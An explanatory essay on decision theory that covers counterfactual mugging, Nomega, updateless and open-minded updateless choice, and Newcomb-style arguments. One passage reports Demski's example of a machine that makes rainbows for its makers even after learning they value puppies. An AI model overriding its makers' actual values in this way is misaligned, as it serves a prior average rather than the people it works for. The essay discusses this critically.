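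Pascal's best protection may be a second person with a different story. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competing persuaders push each other towards stories that fit the evidence closely and so move beliefs less. Suppose a bystander says that the flames have exactly the shape that a certain make of projector produces. If Pascal's prior for such a trick was one in a billion, this story fits a million times better than the mugger's, so he believes the bystander and keeps his wallet. He does so even though the bystander may have made up the projector on the spot.

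## Acting on the prior after the evidence is in

So far, Pascal has needed only the right credences to decide well. Once he knows how likely the mugger is to deliver, he can weigh the promised days against his wallet. The right credences are no longer enough if his reward depends on what he would have done had the evidence been different.

### Omega's coin

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest being who can predict what anyone would do, appears before a woman and says that he has just tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so he asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails. Nesov rules out the ordinary reasons for paying by stipulating that she will never see Omega again and that nothing else depends on her answer.

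| | If she would pay on tails | If she would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950 | $0 |
| After heads | $10,000 | $0 |
| After tails | −$100 | $0 |

Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. If he were right only 51% of the time, then before the toss, someone who would pay could expect $2,500 and someone who would refuse could expect $2,450.

If the woman had known about the offer in advance, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused to pay. But she hears about it only after the coin has landed. The dispute is over whether she should now pay, as she would have bound herself to do.

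### Policies and credences

On the updateless view, she should. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes the method. She compares policies, which are rules that assign an action to everything she might observe, and picks the one with the highest expected utility on her prior. She then does what that policy prescribes for what she has observed. The policy of paying on tails has an expected value of $4,950 on the prior, so she pays. Choosing a policy this way is one of the two ideas behind updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

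She has changed her credence like anyone else and need not doubt that the coin landed tails. If a bystander offers her an even bet on tails, she accepts, because "bet on tails if I see tails" is the best betting policy. But she still counts the heads outcome when deciding whether to pay the $100, because what she does on tails affects what Omega would give her on heads.

In most situations, an act doesn't affect the possibilities that the evidence has ruled out, so updateless choice agrees with ordinary updating. If Bostrom's mugger offers 10¹⁰ happy days, for example, Pascal approves in the morning of paying if the sky burns, and he still approves when it does, so an updateless Pascal also pays. He would refuse only if he ignored the sky, because he would then value the offer at a millionth of a util.

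*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that an updateless agent must both choose a policy instead of a single act and evaluate it without conditioning on what she has observed. Choosing a policy is not enough by itself, because if the woman compares policies after taking the tails result into account, "pay on tails" is worth −$100 and she refuses.

A card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the same structure without Omega. A player draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to her opponent, who can predict how she plays. He then states his probability p that the card is high, and she loses p² dollars. If she never shows her card, she loses 25 cents whichever card she draws. If she always shows low cards, she loses nothing on those, but hiding a high card gives it away and costs her a dollar, so she loses 50 cents on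 average. She therefore does better on average by hiding low cards, even though showing one she has drawn would save her 25 cents.

Updateless choice sometimes favours refusing to hand over money. Suppose a blackmailer demands $100, threatens to do $1,000 of damage if he isn't paid, and threatens only people he predicts will give in. Once he has made the threat, paying looks cheaper. But a policy of paying costs $100, while a policy of refusing costs nothing because he never makes the threat. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* uses a case of this kind to argue for choosing policies. A policy of refusing doesn't have this advantage against a mugger who threatens everybody.

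### Nomega

One reader of Nesov's post replied by inventing Nomega, who asks for nothing. Nomega predicts whether you would pay if Omega asked you for $100, and gives you $10,000 if you would refuse.

Let q be the prior probability of meeting Omega and r the prior probability of meeting Nomega instead. The two policies are then worth:

- paying Omega on tails: 4,950q
- refusing: 10,000r

Paying is better only if 4,950q exceeds 10,000r, so Omega must be more than about 2.02 times as likely as Nomega. Only this ratio determines which policy is better, so if each has a prior of one in 10²⁰, refusing is still better, though by very little. The same reader imagined a magic box that contains Nomega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Someone about to open it should plan to pay if p is below 99/299, or about 33%.

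Suppose a woman is sure she will meet one of them and thinks each equally likely. Her best policy depends on how much she knows when she chooses it.

| What she takes into account | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $2,475 | $5,000 | refuse |
| She has met Omega, not Nomega | $4,950 | $0 | pay |
| She has met Omega, and the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 | refuse |

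Paying is the better choice only in the middle row. An updateless theory can recommend paying only if it updates on Omega's existence but not on how the coin landed.

Nesov's readers disagreed about whether the agent may update on meeting Omega. One said that once you have met Omega, the chance that he exists is about 1, while the chance that Nomega exists remains close to 0. Another objected that "you aren't supposed to be updating". *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, a later discussion of the same problem, turns the objection into a dilemma. If the agent updates on meeting Omega, she seems to have no reason not to update on the coin too. If she does not update, she must follow the policy that was best on her original prior, and the possibility of Nomega may mean that this policy is to refuse to pay.

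A defender can correctly say that a policy may prescribe different acts in different circumstances, so an updateless agent can treat Omega differently once she meets him. But she still can't ignore Nomega. Once the sky opens, Pascal can ignore the possibility that it stayed shut, because nothing he does then affects that case. Nomega's gift, however, depends on exactly what the agent does when Omega asks her for money. So if she raises Omega's weight when she meets him, she breaks the strict updateless rule.

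Under a looser rule, she would keep what she knows about the game and set aside only the result of the toss. This is easiest to defend if, as another reader suggested, Omega is familiar to people and has long kept promises of this type, because they could then decide how to treat him before he tossed a coin for them. In Nesov's example, however, the woman learns of the game and the result together, so she never has the point of view described in the middle row, where she knows about Omega but not the result.

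### Getting rid of Nomega

A complexity penalty might keep Nomega's weight low, because describing him requires describing Omega's game and then adding a being who predicts how people would play it. If the addition takes two bits or more, Omega is at least four times as likely and paying is the better choice. One participant in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* argues similarly that an agent with a broad prior pays because muggers are more likely to exist than "anti-muggers".

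The person who had raised the problem replied that the size of the reward matters as well as those two probabilities. Suppose Nomega's description is 100 bits longer than Omega's. A version of him who gives refusers 3↑↑↑3 dollars needs only a few bits more, and the prize easily makes up for the lower probability. But another being, hardly more complicated, might give the same prize to people who *would* pay Omega. The woman's decision then depends on which of two beings she has never met is slightly more likely, and Omega's $10,000 no longer matters. This is Pascal's mugging again, except that no one has made the offer.

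With ordinary prizes, the opposite beings might cancel. Let m be the prior probability of a being who gives $10,000 to people who would pay Omega. Paying is then the better policy if:

4,950q + 10,000m > 10,000r

If m equals r, any positive q is enough. But if Omega is only a thousandth as likely as Nomega, m can fall short of r by at most about 0.05%. As with the many-muggers reply, such a close balance is plausible only for someone with no evidence about Omega or Nomega.

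Another participant prefers to exclude Nomega by stipulation. On this view, a thought experiment tests one feature of a decision theory, just as a laboratory experiment isolates one cause. If beings from outside the example affect the answer, one should change the example until they don't. Nesov's readers may therefore assume that r is 0, as they already assume that the coin is fair.

This is a fair way to test whether updateless reasoning can ever favour paying, and it can. But the stipulation has to apply to the woman's prior. Becoming sure of Omega when he appears is not enough, because Nomega still judges her by the policy she would have followed. Someone who actually met Omega would have to estimate how likely each being was beforehand, and the example doesn't show how.

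### Open minds

The woman may have had no prior for Omega. *Embedded Agency* notes that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, and few people have considered a being that tosses a coin and rewards those who would have paid if it had landed the other way.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), propose that an agent may revise her prior when she thinks of a possibility she had overlooked, whereas a closed-minded agent sticks to her original plan. As in de Finetti and Savage's guideline, the open-minded agent asks what prior she should have had at the start. She then follows the best policy under that prior among those consistent with what she has already done, rather than conditionalizing the prior.

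In their example, Alice is playing Chicken against a driver who predicts her responses and moves first. Each can dare or swerve. Alice gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if both dare and they crash. He swerves if he predicts that she will dare whatever he does, so she plans to dare. To her surprise, he dares. It now occurs to her that he may be a crazy driver, who dares no matter what he predicts.

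Let p be the prior she should have given to crazy drivers. A policy of always daring is worth −10p, because she crashes only into crazy drivers. A policy of swerving when the other driver dares is worth −1, because normal drivers will take advantage of it. So always daring is better if p is below 1/10.

| Alice's method | If p should have been 1/20 | If p should have been 1/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | dare | dare |
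| Open-minded | dare | swerve |
| Ordinary updating | swerve | swerve |

If Alice updates in the ordinary way, she sees that the other driver has already dared, compares −1 with −10, and swerves in both cases. His move leads an open-minded Alice to consider the hypothesis that he is crazy, but she doesn't count it as evidence for that hypothesis. In the left-hand column she still dares, although a normal driver who predicted this would have swerved, so she is certain to crash. She does this because if she were disposed to swerve here, every normal driver would dare.

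She can easily slip from this into ordinary updating, because she chooses her new prior after seeing what happened. To check, she can ask what p she would have chosen if she had read about crazy drivers at home. If a high p seems right only because of the other driver's move, she is using that move as evidence. Macé and colleagues leave open how to set the new prior, and they would also like to let agents revise a prior when they discover better principles for setting one. That would be sensible, but it would make revising a prior even harder to distinguish from updating, since almost any argument for a higher prior could count as such a discovery.

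Open-mindedness at least explains why the woman might treat Omega and the coin differently. She always knew that coins can land tails, but she had never thought of Omega, so meeting him gives her a reason to revise her prior and the toss does not. This doesn't settle whether she should pay. If Omega is the only such being she has thought of, she will pay. If a passer-by then mentions Nomega, she must revise her prior again and may end up keeping her money.

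A normal driver can exploit this by daring on purpose to make Alice think of crazy drivers. If she decides that p should have been 1/5, she swerves and gets −1 instead of 0. A critic in the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness* says that an opponent could likewise invent a threat she had never imagined and wait for her to give in, and asks, "What if anything does this buy us?"

Clifton replies that opponents gain only by making Alice aware of things she would have wanted to know from the start. This seems right in the game of Chicken. With p at 1/5, Alice would lose 2 on average by always daring, so she does better to swerve and let normal drivers exploit her. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no rule can both follow the best policy on the revised prior and avoid such exploitation. The reply is weaker when the opponent can also influence how likely Alice thinks the new possibility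 should have been, as a mugger who makes the sky burn surely can.

### Letting the hypotheses bargain

An agent may also need to learn which of several familiar possibilities is true. Abram Demski's 2026 summary of this research, also called *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, describes its aim as "allowing some changes in probabilities, without fully updating on evidence". His most concrete proposal is in *Geometric UDT* (2025).

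Demski imagines a machine whose makers value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability. It will soon find out which. In either world, it can make rainbows, worth 100 to people who value them, or puppies, worth 90 to people who value them. Suppose the makers want what they value in every possible world, including those where their counterparts value the other thing. Making rainbows in both worlds is worth 200 if the makers value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, so its expected value under the prior is 100. Making whatever the people in each world value has an expected value of 95, half of 100 plus half of 90. An updateless machine therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that its makers value puppies.

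To prevent this, Demski treats the choice of policy as a bargain between the hypotheses. By default, the machine does what an ordinary updater would do, and it may depart from that only if neither hypothesis does worse. In this example no departure helps both, so the machine makes what its makers value. One reader objected that if people don't care which world they are in, making rainbows everywhere is correct because rainbows are easier to make. Demski answers that the makers want the machine to serve their true values, whatever those are, and not an average of their guesses.

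In Omega's game, this procedure's answer depends on how one divides the possibilities into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying yields $100 less than the fallback under tails, so the woman refuses. If the whole game is one hypothesis, paying yields $4,950 more than the fallback on average, so she pays, unless the list of hypotheses also includes Nomega.

### Keeping the $100

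The woman could avoid all these difficulties by updating on everything she has learned and refusing to pay. She knows that the coin landed tails, so paying would cost her $100 and benefit no one in the actual world. She also does not have to settle how likely Nomega was before she met Omega.

The usual reply is that payers do better on average. Schwarz rejects this style of argument in a related case, Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts a million dollars in a box if she expects a player to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects him to also take a second box, which contains $1,000. Players who take one box usually end up richer. Schwarz still thinks it rational to take both, because the boxes' contents are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000 either way. On this view, an act can be irrational even if a predictor rewards people for being disposed to do it.

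The argument from wealth is even weaker in Omega's game. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box can at least cite the million dollars they won. But among people whose coin landed tails, those who refused to pay are $100 richer than those who paid.

Someone who updates can also admit that binding herself beforehand would have been useful. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defend standard decision theory this way, using a story about Eve. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to her one by one. Each is worth its share of the apple, but if she accepts infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden, a loss of 10. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking the next one makes her slightly better off, so she takes them all and ends up at −9. Arntzenius and his colleagues say that her reasoning is sound and her only problem is that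 she can't commit herself to stopping. One can say the same of the woman who refuses Omega, and if she expects to meet him again, she can sign her contract now.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues against this defence. He rejects it for reasons similar to those he gives against an earlier defence, which blamed a theory's bad results on agents who cannot choose their acts at random. He favours having an agent carry out her part of the plan that was best according to her initial credences, which is close to updateless choice.

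The case for paying is stronger in a symmetrical version of the game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives $10,000 to anyone he predicts would have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay are certain to gain $9,900, and people who always refuse get nothing. Payers no longer have to appeal to an average that includes an outcome they know didn't happen. A committed updater can still correctly say that keeping the $100 doesn't affect the gift once the coin has landed, but she always ends up with nothing.

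Intuitions in favour of paying in Nesov's own version may come from features he excluded. One reader imagined a neighbour who, on your behalf, pays $100 for one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 draw and picks the losing one. Most people would pay him back. But unlike Omega, which has lost nothing and will not return, he is a friend who has lost $100, and you may want him to do you such favours again.

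The case for refusing becomes stronger if Omega returns every week with the same request about the *same* toss, and would have paid out every week on heads. Judged from the prior, paying is as good a policy as it was the first time, so a strictly updateless woman goes on paying. After two years she has spent $10,400 on an outcome she always knew had not occurred. It is also harder to defend agreeing when Omega asks for something terrible. Another reader asked what one should do if Omega had wanted 15 murders instead of $100, in return for some immense benefit on heads. A natural answer, that one has more probably gone mad than met Omega, casts doubt on the credences but doesn't show that agreeing would be wrong if the story were true.

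*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the two sides may be answering different questions. Academic critics judge an act by what it achieves once the evidence is in, while updateless-style theories can be read as accounts of what to commit to. This reading explains why both sides agree that the woman should sign a contract if she hears of the game in time. It doesn't settle what she should do in Nesov's example, where she has signed nothing and the coin has already landed tails.
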